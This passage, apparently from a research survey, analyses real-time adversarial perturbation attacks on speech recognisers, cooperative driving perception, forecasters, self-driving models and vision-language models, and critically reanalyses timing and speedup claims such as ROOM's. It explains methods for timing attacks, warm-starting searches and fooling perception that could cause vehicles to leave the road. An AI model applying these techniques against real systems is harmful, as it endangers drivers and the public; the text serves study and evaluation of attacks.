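Future speech is especially hard to predict because a speaker can continue a sentence in many ways. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) avoid this problem by predicting the perturbation instead of the speech. A loudspeaker in the room plays the perturbation, a quiet sound similar to an air conditioner, to protect a conversation from being transcribed by speech-recognition software.

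The network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of sound, which starts playing half a second later. The end of that sound therefore coincides with speech a full second after the last that the network received. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(x_{\le t} + g_\phi(x_{\le t-d-\ell})),\, y_t\big)\big],$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the speech up to time $t$, $f$ is the speech recogniser, $y_t$ is the correct transcript, $d$ is the delay and $\ell$ is the length of the sound, both 0.5 seconds. Many different words can follow the same two seconds of speech, so training favours a sound that disrupts most of the likely continuations.

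The forward pass takes only 0.014 seconds. Most of the half-second delay allows for recording the speech and playing the sound. Chiquier and colleagues also tried delays of 0.75 and 1 second, but the half-second delay worked best.

The table shows the word error rate of DeepSpeech, the recogniser the attack was trained against. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%. The amplitude of the added sound was limited to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude.

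| Added sound | Computing time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 11.3% |
| White noise | 0.0006 s | 12.8% |
| PGD fitted to earlier speech | 3.13 s | 20.5% |
| Predicted perturbation | 0.014 s | 80.2% |
| PGD fitted to the speech it disrupts | 3.13 s | 100.9% |

The PGD perturbation fitted to earlier speech took 3.13 seconds to compute, but Chiquier and colleagues tested it as though it had been ready in time. Its weak result therefore comes from being out of date, and a faster processor would not have helped. In cooperative perception, HetPoison's perturbation lost very little effectiveness when Wang and colleagues applied it one frame late. A view of the road changes less in 100 ms than speech, which can move on to a different sound in that time.

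The predicted perturbation was less effective against Wav2Vec2, a recogniser not used in training. It raised the word error rate from 3.8% to 28.0%. White noise at 12.5 times the perturbation's amplitude raised it to 70.3%, but would also be more intrusive for people in the room.

The comparison doesn't include a universal perturbation trained with the same loss, so it can't show how much the network gains from using the speaker's audio. Chiquier and colleagues argue against universal perturbations because software could subtract a fixed pattern from the recording. *VSMask* (2023) also predicts perturbations, but it aims to stop voice-synthesis software from imitating a person's live speech.

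### Planning two frames ahead

An attacker who can't perturb the current frame in time can aim at a later one. If the work takes $W$ and frames arrive every $T$, the attacker has to aim at least

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{W}{T} \right\rceil$$

frames ahead, where the brackets round up.

*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind, called MVIG. The attacker controls one vehicle in a cooperative-perception system and uses it to add a nonexistent car to the shared view or hide a real one. Other vehicles with a clear view of the same place may notice the contradiction, so MVIG looks for areas that they see poorly.

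The work has four parts. A network uses the last five frames to predict which areas will be vulnerable two frames later, which takes 14 ms. Up to five steps of PGD then compute the perturbation in 88 ms. Adjusting it to its new position takes 3 ms, and the remaining operations take 10 ms. The total is

$$14 + 88 + 3 + 10 = 115 \text{ ms}.$$

Frames arrive every 100 ms, so a perturbation aimed one frame ahead would arrive 15 ms late. Aiming two frames ahead gives the attacker 200 ms, with 85 ms to spare. In Gong and colleagues' notation, the delay $d$ is one frame, and the perturbation for frame $t$ depends on data up to frame $t-2$.

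Communication delays can use up that margin. Tao and colleagues assume that data from other vehicles arrive within one frame, and put typical radio delays at 20 to 100 ms. If the data took more than 85 ms to arrive, the attacker would miss the 200 ms deadline and have to aim three frames ahead. The times are also from a server with an Nvidia RTX A5000 graphics card, and a slower computer in a car would reduce the margin further.

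Tao and colleagues report that MVIG runs at up to 29.9 frames a second, although its computing time is 115 ms. The frame rate is a throughput for a version that carries the same perturbation from one frame to the next, so the 102 ms for prediction and PGD is spread over five frames. An attacker who wanted a new perturbation for every frame would fall 15 ms further behind each time, unless the computer could work on two frames at once.

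Despite the two-frame gap, MVIG succeeded in 94.3% of attempts to add a car and 96.8% of attempts to remove one from a system without defences. The rates were 92.4% and 98.0% for an earlier attack that did not choose its location in this way. The two attacks differed much more against CAD, a defence that compares the vehicles' maps of occupied and empty space. CAD stopped the earlier attack in 83.5% of attempts to add a car, but stopped MVIG in 32.0%.

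Nobody has measured well how much a longer horizon reduces accuracy. Tao and colleagues expect predictions to become less certain as $m$ grows, but their analysis of the horizon gives no success rates for different values. Joe and colleagues found that planning for more future inputs improved their attack up to a point, after which wrong predictions made it worse. But they varied how far ahead the attacker planned, while still applying the perturbation to the current input. Chiquier and colleagues' preference for the shortest delay is more direct evidence, but it covers only three delays.

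In theory, any attack can meet its deadline if the attacker computes the perturbation for a frame far enough in the future. At 30 frames a second, Joe and colleagues' driving attack would have to target a frame eight frames ahead, and Adversarial Flow Matching, which takes 6.7 seconds, would have to target one about 200 frames ahead. Most objects in traffic barely move over two frames, but over 200 some of the cars will have left the picture, and the result would depend almost entirely on the attacker's prediction.

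### Choosing the moment

An attacker who needs only a few successes can skip some frames. This leaves more time between perturbations, so a computer too slow to perturb every frame may still be fast enough. Skipping frames doesn't give the attacker more time to perturb each chosen frame, unless the attacker can tell in advance which frames those will be.

*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of which inputs to attack as a version of the secretary problem. In the classic problem, an employer interviews $n$ candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. In the $k$-secretary problem, the employer hires $k$ of them and wants the highest total value. For the attacker, the candidates are the inputs in a stream, and an input's value is the victim model's loss if the attacker perturbs it. The attacker is limited to $k$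 attempts because each altered input raises the risk of detection.

The VIRTUAL+ algorithm first processes part of the stream without attacking and keeps a list of the $k$ highest values. It then selects any input whose value is at least as high as the lowest on the list. The new value replaces the lowest one, which makes the next selection harder. The algorithm stops after $k$ selections.

Suppose the attacker can make two attempts in a stream of ten inputs with the values 5, 3, 8, 4, 6, 2, 9, 7, 10 and 1. The attacker only watches the first four, after which the list holds 8 and 5. The fifth input, a 6, beats the 5, so the attacker perturbs it and the list becomes 8 and 6. The sixth is too low. The seventh, a 9, qualifies and uses up the last attempt, so the attacker misses the later 10. The two perturbed inputs total 15, or 79% of the best possible 19.

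Mladenovic and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average over all possible orders. If the attacker watches a share $\alpha$ of a long stream, their bound for $k = 2$ works out as

$$3\alpha - 3\alpha^2 + 2\alpha^2 \ln \alpha.$$

With two attempts, the attacker's guarantee is highest when they watch the first 38% of the stream ($\alpha \approx 0.38$). They then achieve at least 42.7% of the best possible total on average. The guarantee rises to 45.7% for three attempts and 47.7% for four. For a single attempt, the best possible guarantee is $1/e$, about 37%.

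These guarantees depend on frames arriving in random order, which describes video poorly. Consecutive frames look alike, and a car may drive for minutes on an empty road before it reaches a busy junction. If the valuable frames all came at the beginning, the attacker would still be observing and would not attack them.

The method also does little to relax the deadline. To learn an input's value, the attacker has to compute its perturbation and the resulting loss, then decide immediately whether to attack that input. The attacker therefore does this computation for nearly every input and discards most of the results. Without access to the victim model, the attacker has to estimate the values on a surrogate model, which adds errors to the ranking.

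In their experiments, FGSM combined with an algorithm for choosing inputs sometimes transferred to an unknown victim better than PGD did. A good choice of inputs can thus make up for using a perturbation that takes less computation, which helps an attacker with little time.

### Does confidence show when to attack?

A signal that takes less computation than the loss would let the attacker decide, before computing a perturbation, whether to attack. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) uses the forecaster's own uncertainty. It attacks a neural network that predicts electricity consumption one minute ahead. With each forecast, the system produces a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a given probability. *INTARG* attacks when the interval is among the widest recent ones, with a threshold set so that this happens at about one time step in ten.

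Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attack when the forecaster's interval is wide, which often means at peaks in demand. They describe these as the moments when the forecaster is most confident, but a wide interval normally means that it is uncertain. This fits their own explanation that the intervals widen when consumption is volatile and narrow when it is stable.

The forecast error under INTARG was up to 2.42 times the error under an attack that didn't select its moments. Both errors cover only the time steps under attack, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues don't report the error on those steps without an attack. Volatile moments are hard to forecast anyway, so some of the difference would probably exist even if nobody had altered the data.

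The effect of the budget supports the same conclusion. On one household's data, tripling the budget of an iterative version of FGSM raised the error from 0.129 to 0.287 under the unselective attack, but only from 0.280 to 0.310 under INTARG. If the perturbations had caused most of INTARG's error, tripling the budget should have raised it by more than 11%, unless the attack had already reached its limit at the smallest budget.

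The readings in this setting are a minute apart, so speed is not an obstacle. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues give no computing times. Their evidence concerns which moments to choose, but without the missing error rates, it doesn't show whether the choice helps.

### Are a few altered frames enough?

In driving, the attacker may care most about when the error appears, because an abrupt change in steering leaves less time to react than a gradual one of the same size. Joe and colleagues tested this by having PGD maximise the gap between the largest and average steering errors in a sequence. At the largest budget, this roughly doubled the gap compared with their ordinary attack. The test shows that an attacker can control the timing of the error, but it doesn't show that altering a few frames would be enough, because the attack still perturbed every frame.

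Zeng and colleagues propose altering only occasional frames. They base this on the stronger claim that altering a single frame at a critical moment, such as just before an intersection, can make a self-driving car leave its planned path.

The simulations altered every tenth frame, which amounts to 180 frames in a one-minute drive at 30 frames a second. Over ten routes, the attacked car completed an average of 17.3% of the route, compared with 100% without an attack, and its average off-road rate was 40.1%. These results support the claim that an attacker can leave nine frames in ten untouched, but the simulations didn't test whether altering one frame is enough, or whether a chosen moment works better than a regular schedule.

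The results also don't show that the driving model needs a sophisticated attack to fail. With FGSM, the car completed 42.3% of the route. With two other image-altering methods, it completed 5.1% and 0%, but Zeng and colleagues point out that in those cases it mostly stopped moving, which is less dangerous than leaving the road. The comparison doesn't include random noise, so it's unclear how much disturbance the model could have tolerated in one frame out of ten.

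Choosing a critical moment would also make timing harder in one respect, because the attacker would have to hit a particular frame, such as one just before an intersection, which a regular schedule does not require. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 93 metres in the 6.7 seconds it takes to compute one perturbation. The attacker would have to start computing that far before the chosen point and predict what the camera will record there, including the positions of other cars and the colour of the traffic light.

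## Starting the search from a precomputed pattern

An attacker who can't predict the next input may still know roughly what perturbation that input will need. If the perturbations that turn one class into another are similar, one that worked on an earlier input is a reasonable first guess for the next. A hybrid attack computes this guess offline and adapts it to the new input online.

Guesmi and colleagues posed this as a research problem in 2022. Their solution, ROOM (Real-time Online-Offline attack construction Model), starts the search from a pattern computed offline. They report that it speeds up attacks by up to 90 times, but based on their own step counts, the speedup appears to be about twofold.

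### What a better start is worth

The three-input classifier from the first section, with score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$, shows how a warm start saves time. Suppose an input of class A has a score of 1.1, the L-infinity budget is 0.2 and the PGD step size is 0.12. If the search starts from zero, the first step lowers the score to 0.38. The second step reaches the budget limit and lowers the score to −0.10, which changes the label to B.

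Suppose the attacker has stored the perturbation $(-0.171, 0.114, -0.057)$, which was just large enough to move a different input to the boundary. On the new input, it lowers the score only to 0.30, so the label is still A. One PGD step from there gives the perturbation $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.177)$ and a score of −0.08, which changes the label.

The stored perturbation fails on its own, but starting from it cuts the search from two steps to one. If each step takes 20 ms and the attacker has 24 ms, only the search that starts from the stored perturbation succeeds in time.

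A warm start reduces the number of steps but not the time each one takes, because every step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the victim model. This limits how much time any warm start can save.

### Choosing the pattern offline

ROOM prepares a separate pattern for each pair of classes: a source class, to which the input really belongs, and a target class, which the attacker wants the model to output. The attacker collects $m$ samples of the source class and runs a targeted attack on each, which gives $m$ perturbations. The attacker then computes the correlation between every two of them and keeps the one with the highest sum:

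$$i^\star = \arg\max_i \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{corr}(\delta_i, \delta_j).$$

A perturbation with a high sum resembles most of the others, so it should also resemble the one that the next input will need.

As an example, take three perturbations of a four-pixel image:

$$\delta_1 = (0.2, -0.2, 0.1, -0.1), \quad \delta_2 = (0.2, -0.1, 0.1, -0.2), \quad \delta_3 = (0.1, -0.2, -0.1, 0.2).$$

Each perturbation's entries sum to zero, so the correlation between two perturbations is their dot product divided by the product of their L2 norms. For $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the dot product is $0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.09$. Every norm is $\sqrt{0.1}$, so the correlation is $0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9$.

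| | With $\delta_1$ | With $\delta_2$ | With $\delta_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_1$ | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| $\delta_2$ | 0.9 | – | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| $\delta_3$ | 0.3 | −0.1 | – | 0.2 |

The attacker keeps $\delta_1$, which is a very good starting point for an input that needs a perturbation close to $\delta_2$ but a poor one if the input needs something close to $\delta_3$.

The attacker wants a pattern that brings new inputs close to the boundary, and correlation is only a proxy for this. Correlation ignores size, so halving every entry of $\delta_1$ would leave its sum at 1.2, although the smaller pattern would be less effective. It also weights every pixel equally, even if the victim model barely reacts to some of them. The attacker could instead add each candidate to the other samples and measure the loss. With 100 samples, this would take 9,900 forward passes, or about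 40 seconds at 4 ms each, which hardly matters offline.

Choosing one of the existing perturbations also has a cost when they differ a lot. Suppose that they all have the same length and that every two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. Any single perturbation then has a correlation of $\rho$ with each of the others. The correlation between their average and each perturbation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}},$$

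which approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ as $m$ grows. With $\rho = 0.25$ and many samples, the average has a correlation of about 0.5 with each perturbation, twice that of any one of them. The attacker can scale the average up to the full budget afterwards. In the four-pixel example, averaging gains little: the average has a mean correlation of 0.76 with the three perturbations, compared with 0.73 for $\delta_1$ if its correlation of 1 with itself counts.

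### Searching from the pattern online

When an input $x$ of the source class arrives, the attacker adds the stored pattern $\delta_{i^\star}$ and runs an ordinary search from there. For PGD, this changes only the starting point, which becomes $x + \delta_{i^\star}$ instead of $x$ or a random point within the perturbation budget. The search then takes as many steps as time allows.

ROOM can also start the Carlini-Wagner attack in this way. That attack searches over the variable $w$, so the attacker has to convert the starting image:

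$$w_0 = \tanh^{-1}\big(2(x + \delta_{i^\star}) - 1\big).$$

Pixels at exactly 0 or 1 would make $w_0$ infinite, so the attacker first moves them slightly inwards.

A warm start puts PGD closer to an input that fools the model, or even at one. The Carlini-Wagner attack also tries to make the perturbation small, so if the stored pattern already fools the model, the attack uses the search to shrink it. Shrinking the pattern doesn't help an attacker with a deadline if it was already within the size limit.

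### The reported frame rates

Guesmi and colleagues tested ROOM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using an Nvidia Tesla K80, a data-centre graphics card from 2014. They report speed as a frame rate, and the last column of the table converts this to time per image.

| Dataset | Attack success | Frames per second | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | up to 1,250 | 0.8 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | more than 60% | 200 | 5 ms |
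| ImageNet | 60% | 16 | 62.5 ms |

On ImageNet, the only one of the three datasets with large photographs, ROOM would take longer than the 33 ms between camera frames at 30 frames a second. A GPU about twice as fast would bring the search itself within that limit, and current GPUs are much faster than a K80. But a faster GPU also allows more steps from a random start in the same time, which makes a precomputed start less important.

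The conference version, which Guesmi and colleagues published with the IEEE, gives the same three frame rates in its abstract and the same speed-up of "up to 90x". No one appears to have independently replicated these timings.

### Accuracy by number of steps

The most informative results give the victim model's accuracy after a fixed number of PGD steps, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. These results don't depend on the graphics card or the timing method.

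| Dataset | Starting point | PGD steps | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Zero | 10 | 84.9% |
| MNIST | Random noise | 10 | 47% |
| MNIST | ROOM pattern | 5 | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1 | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 2 | 32.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ROOM pattern | 1 | 48.81% |

On MNIST, five steps from the ROOM pattern do about as much damage as ten from random noise, which helps an attacker who has time for only five.

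On CIFAR-10, one ROOM step, which starts from the precomputed pattern, lowers accuracy more than one step from random noise but less than two. If accuracy fell evenly between the first and second random-start steps, one ROOM step would be worth 1.45 of them, so the pattern would save less than half a step. It still helps an attacker who has time for only one step, because accuracy falls 13 points further than it would from a random start.

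On MNIST, random noise alone accounts for 38 points of the difference between a zero start and ROOM. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that a random start helps most when there are few iterations, which is the relevant case under a deadline.

It isn't clear why noise helped so much on MNIST. In a linear classifier, noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so on average it doesn't start the search any closer to an error. The noise may have caused some errors by itself, or the gradient at the unaltered image may have given a poor search direction. Knowing the accuracy after adding noise but before taking any steps would help to separate these explanations.

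### How much faster should the attack be?

The step counts put a limit on the speed-up. The calculations that follow are a reanalysis and don't appear in the ROOM paper. Let $c$ be the time per step and $o$ the fixed overhead. If a search needs $k_r$ steps from a random start and $k_w$ steps from the ROOM pattern to do the same damage, the speed-up is

$$\frac{o + k_r c}{o + k_w c} \le \frac{k_r}{k_w}.$$

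Overhead adds the same time to both searches, so it can only make the ratio smaller. The ratio is therefore at most $10/5 = 2$ on MNIST and $2/1 = 2$ on CIFAR-10, although the random start does considerably more damage in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

Guesmi and colleagues report far larger gains. In one comparison at equal success, ROOM runs at 200 frames a second and the conventional attack at 1.4, a factor of 143. Yet they claim a speed-up of only up to 90 times in the abstract, and of up to 12 and up to 5 times in other passages. These three claims are best-case figures, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but none shows what speed-up an attacker should normally expect.

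At 200 frames a second, ROOM has 5 ms per image, while the conventional attack takes 714 ms. If ROOM completes at least one step in that time, the conventional attack has time for at least 142 steps. Yet on CIFAR-10, a random-start search needed only two steps to do more damage than one ROOM step. Those two steps would take at most 10 ms, which allows at least 100 frames a second. The choice of starting point therefore explains at most a factor of two of the speed difference, leaving a factor of about 71 unexplained.

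The gap is even harder to explain at the reported success rate of more than 60%. One ROOM step left accuracy at 48.81%, so its success rate was at most 51.2%, even if every error counts as a success. ROOM would need at least two steps to pass 60%. But two random-start steps lowered accuracy to 32.28%, a success rate of up to 67.7%, so the pattern may save no steps at that level.

The MNIST rate raises a similar question. Five ROOM steps left accuracy at 47.7%, so a 100% success rate would require more than five steps. Fitting them into 0.8 ms would leave less than 0.16 ms per step. That is very fast for a K80 processing one image at a time, even with a small network, so the attack may have processed images in batches. The frame rate would then measure throughput, not latency.

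This assumes that the timed tests used the same networks, perturbation budgets and step sizes as the tests that counted steps. Different settings could change how many steps each search needed, but they would explain the whole gap only if they increased the saving from one step to more than a hundred.

### What could explain the gap

If both attacks ran on the same graphics card, the card can't explain the difference in time per step, because a faster card would speed up both. The quality of the precomputed pattern can't explain it either, because it doesn't affect how long each step takes.

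The software is one possible cause. Guesmi and colleagues used Foolbox, a public library of attacks, but don't state the version or settings. *Gradient-based attacks*, a page of the library's documentation, describes a form of PGD that can run a binary search over the perturbation budget and step size, repeating the whole attack with different values 20 times by default. If the conventional attack ran this search and ROOM ran PGD once, the repetition alone would account for a factor of about 20. The remaining factor of seven could come from more steps in each run.

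The two attacks would then also have had different goals. ROOM would have searched for any perturbation within a fixed budget, while the conventional attack would have adjusted the budget itself, because the binary search uses the budget the user enters only as a starting value. There is no direct evidence that this happened. A single run of PGD with the binary search switched off, on the same images and the same card, would settle the question.

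Another possible cause is that the conventional attack started from zero. On MNIST, ten steps from zero did little damage, so matching ROOM from there could take many more. This doesn't seem enough to explain the CIFAR-10 result. On that dataset, the second step from a random start lowered accuracy by 30 points, so a search from zero should not need more than a hundred steps.

The gap could be larger for the Carlini-Wagner attack, because a warm start might avoid many of its thousands of steps. But an attacker with a deadline would choose the fastest attack that works, so Carlini-Wagner is the wrong comparison if two PGD steps are enough.

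The way ROOM measures time could also distort the frame rates. Its PGD version checks the elapsed time only before each step, so it always completes at least one step, however small the time budget, but starts a second only if the budget is longer than one step takes. If each step took 0.71 seconds, a one-step attack would still count as fast enough for 200 frames a second, because its only step begins within the 5 ms budget. A two-step attack would count as fast enough for at most 1.4 frames a second, although it would take only twice as long (1.42 seconds rather than 0.71).

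This reproduces the reported rates but is unlikely to be the full explanation. A step of 0.71 seconds is far too long for a single CIFAR-10 image, though it might be realistic for a large batch. In the step counts, one ROOM step also did too little damage to reach a success rate of 60%.

### Cheaper steps: YOPO

A warm start reduces the number of steps. Guesmi and colleagues also combined ROOM with YOPO, a separate method that reduces the time per step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed YOPO in *You Only Propagate Once* to speed up adversarial training, which takes about 40 times as long as usual training when each model update uses 40 PGD steps.

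YOPO relies on the fact that the perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. Write the network as $g(f_0(x + \delta))$, where $f_0$ is the first layer and $g$ is the rest. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation is the product of two parts:

$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x + \delta), \qquad p = \nabla_{f_0} L\big(g(f_0(x + \delta)), y\big).$$

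Computing $p$ takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, while the other part involves only the first layer and takes much less time to compute. YOPO therefore computes $p$ once and holds it fixed for $n$ updates of the perturbation before computing it again. After $m$ rounds, it has made $m \times n$ updates with only $m$ full forward and backward passes.

If a full pass takes 8 ms and a first-layer update takes 0.5 ms, ten PGD steps take 80 ms. Five YOPO rounds of two updates each take $5 \times 8 + 10 \times 0.5 = 45$ ms, and two rounds of five take 21 ms. An attacker with 24 ms could therefore make ten YOPO updates instead of three PGD steps.

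These updates are less accurate than PGD steps because $p$ goes out of date as the perturbation changes. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) treats them as steps along an approximate gradient and analyses when the method converges. Zhang and colleagues found that YOPO needed slightly more updates than PGD for comparable results.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, YOPO took a fifth to a quarter as long as PGD training and produced models of comparable robustness. On MNIST, it reached that level within 250 seconds, while training with 40 PGD steps took more than 1,250 seconds. Using fewer PGD steps did not give comparable robustness. A model trained with five steps classified only 42.39% of images correctly under a 40-step attack.

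An attacker can't expect the same gain, because part of YOPO's advantage in training comes from also using every full pass to improve the model's parameters, which doesn't help someone attacking a finished model. Even if the attacker gained the full factor of five and ROOM halved the number of steps, the attack would be 10 times faster. That is close to the 12 times that Guesmi and colleagues claim in one place, but far below 90 or 143.

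The benefit also depends on what the first layer contains. If it's a plain convolution, $f_0$ is linear and its derivative is constant, so with $p$ fixed, all $n$ updates point in the same direction. Under an L-infinity budget, they give the same result as a single PGD step $n$ times as long, followed by one projection. Two rounds of five updates with a step size of 0.02 would be equivalent to two PGD steps of 0.1. An activation function in the first layer makes a difference only where the perturbation changes which units are active. A test of YOPO as an attack should therefore compare it with PGD using larger steps.

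### Small steps favour a precomputed start

The step size affects how useful ROOM's pattern appears. Guesmi and colleagues used small steps of a fixed size. If the budget is 0.2 and the step size is 0.02, five steps from zero change each value by at most 0.1, which is half the budget. A precomputed pattern can use the whole budget before the search begins. On the three-input classifier, five steps of 0.02 lower the score by 0.6, while the pattern $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$ lowers it by 1.2 without any search.

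Some of the pattern's advantage could therefore come from its size, and an attacker can get the same benefit by taking larger steps. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size to the number of steps available. It begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if progress has been poor and resumes from the best point found so far.

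With a sign step of $2\varepsilon$, the starting pattern has almost no effect on the size of the final perturbation. Wherever a value starts between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, moving it by $2\varepsilon$ takes it to the limit or beyond, and the projection then sets it to exactly $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. A good pattern can still improve the direction of the step, because the attacker computes the gradient at the starting point.

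Measuring how much the pattern itself contributes would require tuning the step size separately for each combination of starting point and number of steps. Using the same small step size throughout puts the search that starts from zero at a disadvantage unrelated to the choice of pattern.

### Knowing the source class

To pick the right pattern, the attacker has to know the input's class before the search begins. The victim model's label for the unaltered input is usually enough, but getting it requires an extra forward pass, which takes roughly a third to a half as long as a full step. On CIFAR-10, where the pattern saves less than half a step, the extra pass could use up most of the time saved.

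A video attacker can often avoid the extra pass by assuming that the object is the same as in the previous frame. This assumption fails when the scene changes, and a pattern for the wrong source class may be no better than noise. For a fixed scene, such as a stop sign at a known place, the attacker knows the class in advance.

The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of source and target class, while the thousand classes of ImageNet give 999,000. At one byte per value, patterns for 224 by 224 pixel colour images would take about 150 gigabytes, and the attacker would have to run $m$ targeted attacks for each pattern. An attacker who always wants the same target class needs only 999 patterns, or about 150 megabytes. One pattern per source class is enough for an attacker who accepts any wrong answer.

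Guesmi and colleagues measured something closer to that last case. ROOM aims at a particular target class, but they score it by the victim's loss of accuracy, so any wrong class counts as a success. The score therefore overstates how often the attack produces the target class. If the attacker only wants the model to be wrong, the natural comparison is an untargeted search, which usually needs fewer steps.

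### The missing universal baseline

The timed tests don't include a universal perturbation, although Guesmi and colleagues justify ROOM by the limited success of such perturbations. The universal perturbations from 2016 fooled every ImageNet network tested on more than three quarters of images, while ROOM reached 60% on ImageNet at 16 frames a second. Universal perturbations therefore can't be assumed to be weaker, though this comparison doesn't prove that one would have done better than ROOM, because the perturbation budgets, networks and scoring methods may differ.

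*ReFace* (2022), which studies real-time attacks on face-recognition systems, also compares generators with a universal perturbation, as well as with FGSM and PGD. It trains the universal perturbation by the same procedure as the generator, but replaces the network with a single set of values, $\varepsilon \tanh(\theta)$, so any difference in results between the two comes from adapting the perturbation to the input.

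A similar test for ROOM would train one pattern directly on the same $m$ samples and pair of classes. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes this kind of training, which uses the average loss over the samples, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. ROOM, by contrast, fits each candidate to one sample and only afterwards checks how much it resembles the others.

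The test would then measure both patterns before any online step and after one, two and five steps. If the trained pattern is the better starting point and the search still improves on it, the hybrid approach works, and only ROOM's way of choosing the pattern needs to change.

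## Other starting points, and when they fail to help

A search can begin from a generator's output, a universal pattern, or the perturbation used on the previous frame. In tests published in 2026, one such starting point replaced more than 250 search steps, while on two other systems searching did not improve on the starting point. A rough estimate of a starting point's benefit helps explain these differences.

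### How many steps a start saves

Suppose the loss must rise by $R$ before the model makes the desired error, and each search step raises it by about $g$. A search from zero then takes about $R/g$ steps. If the starting perturbation already raises the loss by $s$, the search takes

$$\frac{R-s}{g} = \frac{R}{g} - \frac{s}{g}$$

steps, so the start saves $s/g$ of them. For example, if the loss must rise by 12 and each step adds 2, a start worth 6 cuts the search from six steps to three.

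The same formula works for the score of the three-input classifier from the first section. In the example for ROOM, the stored perturbation lowered the score by 0.8 and each full step lowered it by 0.72. The formula estimates a saving of 1.1 steps, and the search finished one step sooner.

Computing the starting point may also take time during the attack. If it takes $t_s$ and each step takes $c$, the starting point saves time only if $(s/g)\,c > t_s$, where $s/g$ is the number of steps saved. Adding a stored pattern takes almost no time. If each step takes 8 ms, a generator that takes 2 ms has to save more than a quarter of a step.

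The saving also depends on the search. Halving $g$ doubles the apparent saving, which is how small steps may have flattered ROOM's pattern.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The estimate assumes that a step gains as much from the new starting point as it would from zero. This fails if the starting point leaves less room for a step to lower the score. On the three-input classifier, with score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$ and a budget of 0.2, the pattern $(-0.2, -0.2, -0.2)$ lowers every score by 0.4. But the first and third values are already at the limits that lower the score most, and the second is at the opposite limit from the one it needs. Only the second value can still improve, so a PGD step of 0.12 lowers the score by 0.24, compared with 0.72 from zero.

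| Steps | Total drop in score from zero | Total drop in score from the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The search from zero overtakes the search from the pattern after one step. For an input with a score of 1.1, it changes the label in two steps, while the search from the pattern needs three. The estimate was that starting from the pattern would save about half a step.

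Flat regions of the loss cause a different problem. Suppose a victim model rounds each value to the nearest whole number before using it. Raising a value from 0 to 0.4 then changes nothing, and the gradient is zero, so it gives no sign that adding another 0.2 would make a difference. A starting point at 0.4 therefore doesn't help a gradient search, even though it is close to the rounding threshold. A starting point at 0.6 is already past the flat region, which a gradient search from zero could never cross.

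A starting point can also lead the search to a poor local optimum, where every small change lowers the loss but a distant perturbation would give a higher one. For example, a loss might have one peak of height 0.6 and another of height 1. A start on the slope of the lower peak may have a higher loss than the zero perturbation, yet a search from there stops at 0.6, while a search from zero may climb to 1. More steps don't help once the search has reached the lower peak, but a restart from another point might.

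### A learned start that is almost universal

A generator trained to provide a start tailored to each input, rather than a universal one, can end up producing nearly the same perturbation every time. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a privacy tool for photographs. The tool adds a perturbation that makes vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, less likely to reveal a person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. It runs 100 steps of PGD from a generator's output.

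Across different images, the generator's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.952, where 1 means two perturbations point in the same direction. A single direction contained 93.6% of their energy, the sum of their squared values. Xing and colleagues call this a collapse. The generator's design encourages it, because the generator adds a small network's output to a precomputed universal perturbation and could achieve most of the attack's effect by leaving that perturbation almost unchanged.

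The starting point still helped. With the same number of steps, replacing it with zero reduced the tool's success rate by 4 to 8 percentage points, both at suppressing personal details in descriptions and at making models refuse direct questions. The quality of the models' other answers did not measurably change.

Small steps don't explain this gain, though they might explain ROOM's. The step size starts at 8% of the budget and shrinks to 0.8%, so 100 steps add up to about 4.4 times the budget, enough to move a pixel from one limit to the other twice. Xing and colleagues believe the warm start leads to a local optimum that the search from zero doesn't reach in 100 steps. A longer search from zero would show whether it eventually gets there.

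They also expect the universal perturbation alone to recover most of the gain, and they recommend it as the default starting point, but they have not compared it with the full generator at equal computation. If they are right, an attacker could skip the generator and store one pattern.

The method is still slow. Its 100 steps take 12 to 15 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, or at least 120 ms per step, so not even one step would fit between two camera frames.

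### A generator's output as the start

*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned start with three existing attacks on vision-language models. The attacker wants the model to describe one image as if it showed another. The attacker has no access to the model, so the attacks use several surrogate image encoders and search for a perturbation that makes these networks produce similar features for both images.

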